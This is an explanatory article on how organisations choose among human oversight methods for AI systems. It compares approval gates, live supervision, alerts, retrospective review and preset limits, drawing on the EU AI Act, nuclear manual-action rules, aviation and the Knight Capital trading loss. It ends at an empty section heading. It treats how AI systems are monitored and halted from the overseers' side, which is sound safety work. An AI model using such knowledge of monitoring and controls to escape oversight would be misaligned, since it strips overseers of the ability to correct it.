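# Choosing a Human Oversight Method for an AI System: Timing, Situational Understanding, Reaction Time, Communication Reliability and Controllability

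## What are the methods of human oversight, and what decides between them?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and intervene when it threatens to cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an organisation has to name the people who will do this (the overseers), train them and give them a place in its structure. The paper measures the success of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This measure does not determine when the overseer should act, and the same system usually allows the overseer to act at several different points.

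A guide to human oversight by AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory authority for AI, uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two teaching examples. The system reads a patient's blood values and calculates the next dose. AESIA worries that a physical fault in the device could cause a wrong reading and therefore a wrong dose, which the patient would inject without a doctor checking it. A hospital could guard against this with any of five methods.

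- An approval gate is a method in which no action takes effect until a person approves it. AESIA sets up the pump this way, with a doctor who validates or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it.
- Under live supervision the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. The pump would dose on its own calculation, and a nurse at a screen could halt it.
- In alert-triggered intervention a person acts only when the system or a separate monitor raises an alert, for example when a blood value leaves its normal range.
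- Retrospective review is the inspection of actions after they take effect, in order to correct later behaviour. A doctor would go through a week of doses and change the settings.
- Limits set in advance are boundaries that people fix before operation and revise in the light of results, such as a maximum daily dose that the doctor reconsiders at each check-up.

The cases could all involve the same pump and the same doctor. They differ in what happens to the patient if the doctor does nothing, and in whether the doctor can still prevent a particular bad dose.

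### Approving an action and correcting one

Engineers and lawyers usually classify human oversight by whether the human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find these terms too loose to be useful. Computer scientists apply "human-in-the-loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples at a learning system's request and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux instead propose a causal test, based on whether the process would produce an output without the person.

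They define a person as in the loop if the decision process can never produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, that is, when nobody outside the process intervenes, but in at least one possible run the person's intervention prevents, changes or overrides that output or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

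The test matters most where two arrangements look alike. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale in 2000 that ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels, from a gate to a switch.

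Suppose the doctor is in surgery and misses the message from the pump. The patient gets no insulin if the doctor must approve the dose, but gets whatever dose the system calculated, right or wrong, if the doctor only has ten minutes to veto it. Either outcome can harm the patient, so an organisation choosing between these methods has to decide which failure it would rather have when its overseer is absent.

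Under this classification, a mandatory sign-off is a gate no matter how little thought goes into the approval. By contrast, an overseer with a veto who watches a correct output go through has had no causal effect on it. Baum and Laux do not consider the watching wasted, since the overseer would have stopped a faulty output, and much of good oversight consists of watching attentively without intervening.

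They then divide the corrective role by time. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors operations as they happen and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews the system periodically, perhaps through daily logs or a weekly audit, and adjusts parameters or orders retraining, which affects only later decisions. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets constraints or authorisation boundaries before the system runs and does not monitor it while it runs.

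Oversight is synchronous if a human can intervene before the output takes effect, even if that takes hours, and asynchronous if they can intervene only afterwards. Baum and Laux therefore describe a process that releases its decisions only after a batch review as "synchronous with latency". This example doesn't fit their own test well. If nothing goes out until the reviewer releases the batch, the reviewer seems to be a gate. The reviewer is a switch only if the batch goes out at a fixed time whether or not anyone has read it. An organisation that reviews in batches should check whether its reviewer is a gate or a switch.

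Alert-triggered intervention is not a separate mode in this scheme, and its classification depends on when the alert arrives. The overseer has a synchronous role if there is still time to stop the action, but can only correct what follows if the alert arrives afterwards.

Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so anticipatory oversight needs a further condition. Baum and Laux count a limit as oversight only if people set it for a particular deployment, while the system is in service, and can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. A clinic that lowers a pump's maximum dose for its elderly patients after reading a month of logs meets this condition, but a manufacturer that fixes the maximum in hardware does not. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to stay workable for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to watch. Manheim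 and Homewood (2025) are more guarded in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They argue that limits suffice without a human only if the designers have formalised every relevant system and every scenario in which the limits must hold. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injector pump, but Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible with present methods for a system whose context changes or whose scope of action has no bounds.

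A single product can combine several of these roles. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous vehicle in which the human acts as a gate for lane changes, because the vehicle changes lanes only after the human confirms. The human acts as a switch for routing, because the vehicle chooses its own route to avoid traffic but the human may override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. Oversight of braking is therefore anticipatory, and a person can adjust the sensitivity threshold or the trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Because the suitable method differs between actions, it is more useful to choose one for each action than for the vehicle as a whole.

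Even for one action, which oversight method applies depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the process. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality controller at its end. Without changing anything in the factory, management can describe the line as a system that the controller oversees from outside, or describe the line and controller together as one system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood ask only that the organisation state which description it uses, what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

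Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a process consciously and to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer stands outside the default chain of decisions. A clerk who must click "approve" for each case is therefore part of the process, a conclusion many practitioners would resist, and a clerk who clicks without judging provides no oversight. One person can both oversee a process and take part in it, but someone who runs a process tends to lose the distance needed to criticise it.

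Approval gates are still a useful method, since a gate staffed by someone with time and knowledge does prevent harm. The warning is for organisations that install a gate and assume the reviewer will have both. One remedy Baum and Laux propose is to divide the work among several people, and Gaube and colleagues describe how this might look in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, across many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require such retraining where the rules demand it. Organisations therefore often combine methods and have to decide which to rely on to prevent each kind of harm.

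### Conflicting uses of "in the loop" and "on the loop"

Official usage does not follow Baum and Laux. AESIA defines human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every action of the system, and labels this oversight *ex ante*, before the event. That comes close to the approval gate. It defines human-on-the-loop, however, as intervention *after* a fully automated action, with the possibility of reversing it later, and labels this *ex post*. Baum and Laux would class that as the asynchronous mode only, whereas their "classical" case of a human on the loop is a person at a live dashboard. AESIA's introduction does mention monitoring a system in operation, under the name "human control", but none of its later levels of autonomy clearly matches live supervision. (Its remaining level, human-in-command, expresses the principle that a person bears ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions.)

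Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish "control", which covers operational measures before or during a system's operation, from "oversight", which covers governance and review after the fact. A person who watches the system live and intervenes exercises control. Someone who waits for an anomaly alert performs "passive" oversight, and has to use a control once the alert comes.

| Method | Baum and Laux | AESIA | Manheim and Homewood |
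|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | In the loop | In the loop (*ex ante*) | Control |
| Live supervision | On the loop, synchronous | No clear match | Control |
| Alert-triggered intervention | On the loop, mode depends on when the alert arrives | No clear match | Passive oversight |
| Retrospective review | On the loop, asynchronous | On the loop (*ex post*) | Oversight |
| Limits set in advance | On the loop, anticipatory | No clear match | Control |

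The disagreement matters in practice because AESIA's list of technical documentation includes a document in which the deployer explains whether the system runs with a human in or on the loop. If a company writes "on the loop" to mean a control room with a stop button, the reader may think it means a monthly audit. It is safer to state when the person can act and what happens if they do not.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

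Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers are those who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

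Article 14 requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it does not prescribe a general method. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer and expects the provider to supply the mechanisms that each level needs. A hospital can therefore choose only a method that the product supports. For example, it cannot use a veto window on a pump that cannot delay a dose.

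The article also sets requirements for overseers, which apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be free not to use the system in a given situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

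Baum and Laux read this as requiring a capable person on the loop. They contrast it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A person who approves decisions perfunctorily could satisfy that wording. AESIA, working from the same Article 14, usually recommends approval of each action for high-risk systems. The text leaves room for both readings, but for remote biometric identification it bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate.

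None of this binds high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them recruitment, creditworthiness, biometrics and critical infrastructure;
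- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The insulin pump would fall under the later date because it is a medical device. The general date in the original Act was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legislators postponed it because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. But they chose fixed dates, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension if the standards are late again. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

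### The draft European standard

Article 14 requires proportionate measures but gives no procedure for choosing them. A European standard is meant to supply more detail. CEN and CENELEC (2025), which write European standards, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up their work for the AI Act. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight, logging and transparency as the three subjects of a planned standard on trustworthiness. Human oversight has since become a separate part, the draft prEN 18229-3.

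DIN, the German standards institute, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October 2026. DIN's catalogue still lists it as a draft, so its structure may change before adoption. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the same document, it is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

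In the contents list that DIN publishes, the risk management section begins with the identification of risk scenarios, followed by a clause entitled "Reaction timeframe" and then one on selecting and documenting measures. A separate clause covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and the next covers overload and conflict.

The list names three categories of measure whose titles resemble three of the five methods above: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Approval gates and limits set in advance have no category heading, although a clause on biometric identification is titled "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which sounds similar to the gate in Article 14. Other headings cover measures that deployers implement, tests for automation bias, and functions that let a person disregard, override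 or reverse an output or bring the system into a safe state.

### The factors that decide between the methods

Every intervention after a fault follows the same steps. The fault produces a sign that a person or a monitor can detect, and the sign reaches the overseer, who understands it, decides what to do and issues a command. The command reaches the system, which changes what it is doing. A method that depends on such an intervention fails if any step fails or the steps together take too long. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is due and the causal influence to carry it out. The factors that decide between oversight methods correspond to the steps of an intervention.

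The time available runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. The time margin is the time available minus all the time an intervention takes. If the margin is negative, a person who waits for the sign will act too late.

Operating conditions are the environment and tasks for which the makers designed and tested the system. The more predictable these conditions are, the more of the oversight people can do in advance by setting limits on the system.

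Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. An overseer who lacks it may not know when to press the stop button, even if the button works.

Response time is the time a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act. It is part of the time an intervention takes, and it varies with the person and the circumstances.

The link is the channel that carries information to the overseer and commands back to the system. Because it can fail, an organisation also has to decide on the lost-link behaviour, which is what the system does when it cannot reach its overseer.

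Controllability, the subject of the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, means that an outside agent can observe a system's state and change its behavior. Manheim and Homewood trace the idea to control theory, where it requires a known system and sufficient feedback.

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Some systems reach it just by stopping, but an insulin pump may not, because the patient still needs insulin.

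## How much time is there to prevent harm?

Even a well-trained overseer cannot prevent a harm that arrives before the intervention does. An organisation can check for this with a subtraction:

*Time margin = time available − (detection + link delay + response time + time for the system to obey)*

Suppose a hospital uses a remotely supervised cart to carry laundry. A steering fault sends the cart towards a staircase, which it will reach in 40 seconds. A monitor needs 5 seconds to detect that the cart has left its route, and the alert takes 1 second to reach the overseer. The overseer needs 15 seconds to understand the situation and 5 seconds to decide on a stop. The command takes another second to reach the cart, which needs 4 seconds to halt. The table shows the timing for an overseer who is free when the alert arrives, and for one who is busy with another cart for 20 seconds.

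| | Free overseer | Busy overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 40 s | 40 s |
| Detection | 5 s | 5 s |
| Link, both ways | 2 s | 2 s |
| Wait for the overseer | 0 s | 20 s |
| Understanding | 15 s | 15 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s |
| Stopping | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Time margin** | **9 s** | **−11 s** |

The free overseer stops the cart with 9 seconds to spare. The busy overseer fails, although the equipment and the person are as fast as before. The cart reaches the stairs one second before this overseer understands the alert. A hospital that ran its drills only with idle overseers would not discover this problem.

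The result also depends on when the available time starts and ends. It starts at the first detectable sign, which may come later than the fault. If the steering failed silently and the cart left its route only 10 seconds later, the available time would shrink to 30 seconds and even the free overseer would be a second too late. The available time ends when the cart reaches the stairs, because the sum already includes braking. Someone who set the deadline 4 seconds earlier, at the last moment the command could arrive in time, would have to leave braking out of the sum.

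The subtraction applies directly to live supervision and alert-triggered intervention. Under an approval gate, a bad action has no effect while it waits for approval, so the deadline is when the delay itself starts to cause harm. For an insulin pump, that is how long the patient can safely go without the dose. Retrospective review comes too late to prevent the first harmful action, but if the fault repeats, the reviewer has to find it before the total harm becomes unacceptable.

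### Crediting manual actions at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have a procedure for deciding whether a plant may rely on a person to act in time. They call a manual action "credited" when the plant's safety analysis may rely on it. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the idea to fires.

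A fire can disable the equipment that safely shuts down a nuclear reactor. US rules therefore require plants that were operating before 1979 to have physical protection where duplicate sets of this equipment share a fire area, such as a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants asked for exemptions and proposed sending operators out of the control room to work valves and other equipment by hand.

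The NRC counts the time available from the cue for an action until adverse consequences would occur if nobody acted. Reviewers compare it with the time operators need to diagnose the problem and carry out the action. Carrying it out includes fetching tools and procedures, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. A person overseeing an AI system likewise has to check whether the system stopped after they press a stop button.

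The NRC calls an action feasible if operators can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. Similarly, an organisation that has watched one overseer stop its AI system in time has shown only that this is feasible.

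To show reliability, the plant has to allow extra time for what a drill leaves out. In a real fire, operators may encounter a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio. They may have to put on breathing apparatus or be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. Crews differ in strength, memory and their reactions to smoke and time pressure. The NRC also wants enough time for people to recover from initial mistakes.

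In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of experts how much extra time is enough, while it was considering a rule on manual actions that it later abandoned. The exercise suggested a factor of 2, so an action that takes ten minutes in a drill would need twenty minutes available. The NRC reprints the exercise to illustrate the reasoning and does not require the factor. The factor was not derived for AI systems either, but it gives a sense of how small the cart's margin is. Doubling only the 20 seconds that the free overseer spends on understanding and deciding would turn 9 seconds to spare into an 11-second shortfall.

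An average response time can mislead in the same way. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses the median response time in its calculation. If the median for the hospital's overseers is 20 seconds, half of their responses will take longer than that, and any that takes longer than 29 seconds will fail.

The plant must then have at least one randomly selected, established crew perform the action in a timed demonstration, with minimum staffing and the same equipment and procedures it would have in a fire. The NRC tells plants not to rely on an action until they have demonstrated it this way. Plants need to repeat the demonstration periodically for complex actions, partly because changes to the plant may have blocked a route or moved equipment.

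If the crew is too slow, plant managers can change how the work is done, for example by storing tools where operators will use them or dividing the work among more people. They can instead install physical protection or automatic fire suppression. They can also argue that they underestimated the time available, but they have to show why. An organisation with a failing oversight method has similar choices, and the last is the most tempting because it only requires revising documents.

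The NRC expects only a short justification when several hours are available and the action is simple. When there are tens of minutes at most and the action is complicated, it expects much more rigorous analysis and accepts that its pass-or-fail method may not resolve such cases. One plant's evaluation under these criteria, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes an estimate of how quickly smoke detectors respond and photographs of the equipment that operators would handle.

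The American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 also sets requirements for deciding whether operators may perform a safety action or whether the plant needs an automatic system or a redesign, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. A plant can credit an operator's action, meaning count on it for safety, only if its design allows at least the minimum time set by the standard. These minimums are design margins, and real operators should be faster. The NRC (2014) also added guidance on crediting manual actions to its Standard Review Plan, as Appendix 18-A. The appendix concerns analyses of diversity and defence in depth, which examine whether a plant has enough independent layers of protection.

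Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used the NRC's definition of manual actions in a model of fire risk, but estimated how long the actions take by interviewing operators instead of timing them. Interviews cost less than drills and may be adequate for a statistical model, but they are weaker evidence that a particular crew will be fast enough, because people can misjudge how long their own work takes.

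Critics objected to substituting people for physical protection. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an American campaign group that opposed the proposed rule, pointed out that the NRC had received more than 400 comments on draft criteria in 2003, most of them against letting the industry replace qualified fire protection with manual actions. Public comments don't measure how well operators perform, but there is a real risk that AI deployers, too, will choose human oversight because it is cheaper than fixing the system.

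The nuclear procedure also relies on an estimate of the time available, which many AI deployers will struggle to make. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's temperature and pressure will develop after a fire. An organisation that gives an AI agent access to its e-mail and payment systems may have no similar way to calculate how soon a mistake would become irreparable. It would then have to assume that little time is available, or restrict the agent until the organisation can make an estimate.

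### Authority that changes with the time left

Nuclear reviewers decide before operation whether a person or a machine will take an action, but in aviation the better choice can change during a single take-off. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analyses an aircraft that receives an engine-failure alert while accelerating along the runway. Pilots follow a simple rule based on V1, the take-off decision speed, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway. They abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below V1; otherwise they continue and then make an emergency landing.

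The rule is hard to apply because pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, start closing the throttles. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also produce symptoms similar to an engine failure, and a pilot who cannot tell which it is may hesitate.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It starts from the moment of the alert and compares the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it. The expected loss is the cost of each possible wrong or late decision, weighted by its probability. Inagaki proved that neither should hold authority throughout:

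- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed.
- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

The time margin helps to explain the pattern. At low speed, enough runway remains to stop, so a pilot has time to question a doubtful alert. Close to V1, the same pause may take the aircraft past the speed at which it can stop safely, so the delay is more dangerous even if the pilot's judgement is no worse.

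An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. Inagaki showed that giving pilots authority at all times would require a display that supports the decision directly, with the word "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

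The proof holds under the model's assumptions about costs and errors, but real rejected take-offs are more varied. Air Pilots' *safety briefing note 17 rejected takeoffs* describes a Boeing 737 at East Midlands in 2020. Its captain took control and rejected the take-off above V1 because of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, although company procedures expressly excluded this as a reason. The case shows that pilots do depart from the rule at high speed, but not that a computer designed to judge engine failures would have handled the wind better.

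Someone or something has to initiate any transfer of authority between a person and an automated system. Inagaki cites William Rouse's argument that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an automated aid could probably do the task with little or no help. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, tired participants were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to. An organisation should therefore not depend on a struggling overseer to call for help.

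An oversight method can set in advance the conditions under which control passes from the human to the system. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is imminent. If the pilot responds aggressively enough, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre.

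### Knight Capital: losses that outran diagnosis

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had to deal with a fault whose cause they did not know while it was costing the firm millions of dollars a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives a chronology of the incident. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

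Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. In July 2012 it installed new code for a stock exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the counter that signalled to the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders for the new programme arrived, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

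In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of those minutes.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to orders. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's main risk monitor generated no automatic alerts about financial exposure and did not show the limits that applied. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

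Knight had no supervisory procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. More orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff could not get past the understanding stage of the time budget while the losses grew. They did not need to know the cause to stop the router, but Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally. The failed repair also shows why the NRC wants time allowed to recover from first mistakes.

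Knight had signs of the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its internal systems sent a group of staff e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. By the strict definition of time available, Knight had almost an hour and a half before the first of those trades. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A detectable sign gives people time only if someone has arranged for a person or a monitor to act on it.

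The importance of those e-mails is easier to see in hindsight. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a web operations essay, argues that the SEC's order looks like an in-depth analysis but cannot and should not serve as a post-mortem. This caution seems right, because the SEC was establishing whether Knight had broken a rule on market access, not explaining why the messages seemed unimportant to the people who received them. The order is stronger evidence for the speed of the losses and the absence of an automatic stop than for what an attentive employee would have understood at 8:01.

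### Creating more time

An organisation with a negative margin can often change the times. If the hospital halves the cart's speed, the cart takes 80 seconds to reach the stairs and even the busy overseer has 29 seconds to spare, but laundry deliveries take longer. Most ways of gaining time have a similar drawback, which an organisation should weigh against the harm it expects to prevent.

Holding an AI system's actions before release gives people more time to prevent harm. A company could delay each of an AI agent's payments by an hour, during which an employee could cancel it. This helps only if the employee can recognise a bad payment and the delay does no harm. A broker whose customers expect immediate trades could not use this method.

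Staging lets a fault appear while it can affect only a few cases. Knight staged its installation, copying the new code to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August, when all the servers were in service, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. Each stage has to handle real cases, and someone has to examine the results before the next begins. Knight might have lost far less if it had first sent a few of the new orders through one server at a time.

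Caps on the size and speed of a system's actions allow more time to prevent harm by reducing the rate at which it occurs. When losses accumulate steadily, the time available is roughly the largest tolerable loss divided by the loss per minute. At Knight's average rate of about $10 million a minute, a firm that could tolerate losing $20 million would have had about two minutes. If limits on the router had cut the loss rate to a tenth of that, the firm would have had about twenty minutes.

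Designers can also give overseers more time by making an alarm sound earlier. The NRC describes a reactor where operators begin more than ten manual steps when a water tank reaches its low-level alarm. The plant had set the alarm level to leave them a certain amount of time after it sounded. However, an earlier alarm will usually produce more false alarms, and overseers who receive many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

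Overseers can also save time by acting before they diagnose the problem. The NRC distinguishes reactive actions, for which operators must first work out what has gone wrong, from preventive actions, which they take as soon as they have detected and located a fire. The hospital could instruct its overseers to stop any cart that leaves its route and investigate afterwards. Without the 15 seconds for understanding, even the busy overseer would have 4 seconds left. The instruction makes sense only if a stopped cart is safer than a moving one, which depends on whether the system has a safe state.

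Staffing can remove the wait for a busy overseer. The NRC says that operators a plant relies on for manual actions during a fire should not also have firefighting, security or control-room duties during that fire. A hospital that wants to assume its overseer will respond in 20 seconds needs a similar rule, because an overseer with other duties may be handling another emergency.

Finally, the organisation can replace approval with a veto, so that the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Inagaki reports a computer simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared three ways for a computer to handle an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube at a nuclear plant: waiting for approval, giving the operator limited time to veto, and acting first and then informing the operator. The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, while acting first was best for mental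 workload. Because the operators were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how well real people would use a veto.

### When no person can act in time

Some harms happen too fast for a person to intervene, whatever the organisation does. Inagaki gives the example of Aegis, a naval combat system. In one mode an operator has to press the fire button, but another mode lets the ship defend itself without human intervention because the operator might not finish the necessary actions in time. If an organisation still wants to use such a system, people have to set limits on it beforehand.

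Automatic trading halts are limits of this kind. Before trading begins, people at a firm decide what to measure, such as losses or open positions, and choose a threshold. Software keeps a running total and blocks further orders when the total crosses the threshold. People then investigate and decide whether to resume trading. The halt does not undo earlier trades, so the threshold has to be low enough for the firm to survive losses on the positions it already holds.

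Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but none for the router. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades gathered, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end of the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions had reached about $6.65 billion, growing by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop at $2 million might have acted within about a second, which no employee could have done. A threshold this low might also have halted legitimate trading on other days, and the firm would have had to weigh that risk when setting it.

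People disagree about whether such a limit is human oversight. Critics object that nobody judges the individual case, and the software cannot distinguish a large position taken by mistake from one a customer bought deliberately. Baum and Laux's proposed definition of an overseer gives the objection some support, since someone who sets a threshold and then leaves is not obviously able to monitor anything.

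When people set limits in advance, they can take plenty of time to consider carefully whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. In live supervision and later review, they instead judge whether a particular decision was acceptable. Knight's staff had to make that kind of judgment under extreme pressure, and one of their responses made matters worse.

Inagaki reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The take-off model shows that always giving a human final authority over automation can increase the expected loss. Inagaki therefore considers this principle, which some designers hold, reasonable but unwise to assume in every situation without analysis. However, this argument is about safety and does not establish that the remaining human role counts as oversight.

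The reply is convincing for trading losses, which a firm can add up and compare with a threshold. It is weaker where a person has a claim to individual consideration. A monthly limit on wrongful biometric identifications would not help a person whom the police stop today because of one. The EU AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches reflects this concern. If a decision needs individual consideration and there is no time for it, the organisation should slow the process down or not automate the decision.

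Where limits are suitable, people still need to oversee them. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to set credit and capital thresholds in advance and regularly review whether their controls work, and it requires the chief executive to certify compliance. This resembles Baum and Laux's condition that people can revise a limit while it is in use. A trading firm meets that condition if a named person examines each halt, looks for losses that stayed just below the threshold, and has the authority to change the threshold.

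Such reviews matter because a limit covers only the errors its designers anticipated. Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best market price when the router received it. The control did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It also did not limit how many orders the router sent.

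## How predictable are the system's operating conditions?

A limit can also fail because the system's surroundings change. Suppose the hospital caps the speed of its laundry cart so that the cart can always stop before the stairs, but the engineers measured braking only on dry floors. If a pipe leaks into the corridor and the cart needs twice the distance to stop, it can fall down the stairs while staying within its speed limit. A person who saw the water could have kept the cart out of the corridor.

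Limits set in advance suit conditions that an organisation can foresee. Where new situations keep arising, it needs someone who can judge them at the time. To find out which case applies, the organisation has to ask how much conditions vary, how much of that variation testing covered, and whether anyone can tell when conditions leave the tested range.

Even a large number of tests can leave most operating conditions untested. Suppose the hospital's floors may be dry or wet, its corridors empty or crowded, and its lights on or off, which makes eight combinations. If the cart completes 1,000 test trips on dry floors in empty, lit corridors, the hospital has tested only one of the eight. Those trips provide good evidence about that combination but almost none about wet floors. Test results also apply only to the version that the engineers tested, so if a system keeps learning while in use, the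 results can stop being accurate even if its surroundings stay the same.

Detection matters because even a well-tested cart may eventually encounter a wet floor. If the cart has a moisture sensor, it can stop and alert the overseer. Without one, alert-triggered intervention can't work for this hazard, so the hospital would have to watch the cart live or keep it off floors that might get wet.

### The operational design domain

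Makers of automated vehicles write down each system's operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines this as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, location, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives itself only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

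The ODD determines which situations a vehicle will meet, and therefore what engineers have to test. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, contrasts a shuttle whose urban routes include pedestrians and cyclists with a system designed only for dry, divided motorways.

Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should drive safely inside the boundary and also detect when the defined conditions no longer hold. It should then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a condition of minimum risk. If the developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the boundary, they may have to restrict the boundary further.

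An organisation could write a similar boundary for any AI system, but each condition needs a check. A sensor or a porter can inspect the floor to confirm "dry floors", but nobody can say when "normal circumstances" stops being true. The boundary also contains only the conditions its writers thought of. If nobody at the hospital considers that a fire drill might fill the service corridor with people, the list will omit it and no sensor will check for it.

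A vehicle at level 5, the highest level of driving automation, has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD), meaning it can operate everywhere, according to *Road Vehicles*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the international standard on specifying ODDs. A company that lets an AI agent act on any website makes a similar claim about the agent and would need similarly broad evidence.

### Limits on the system, limits on the environment, and supervision

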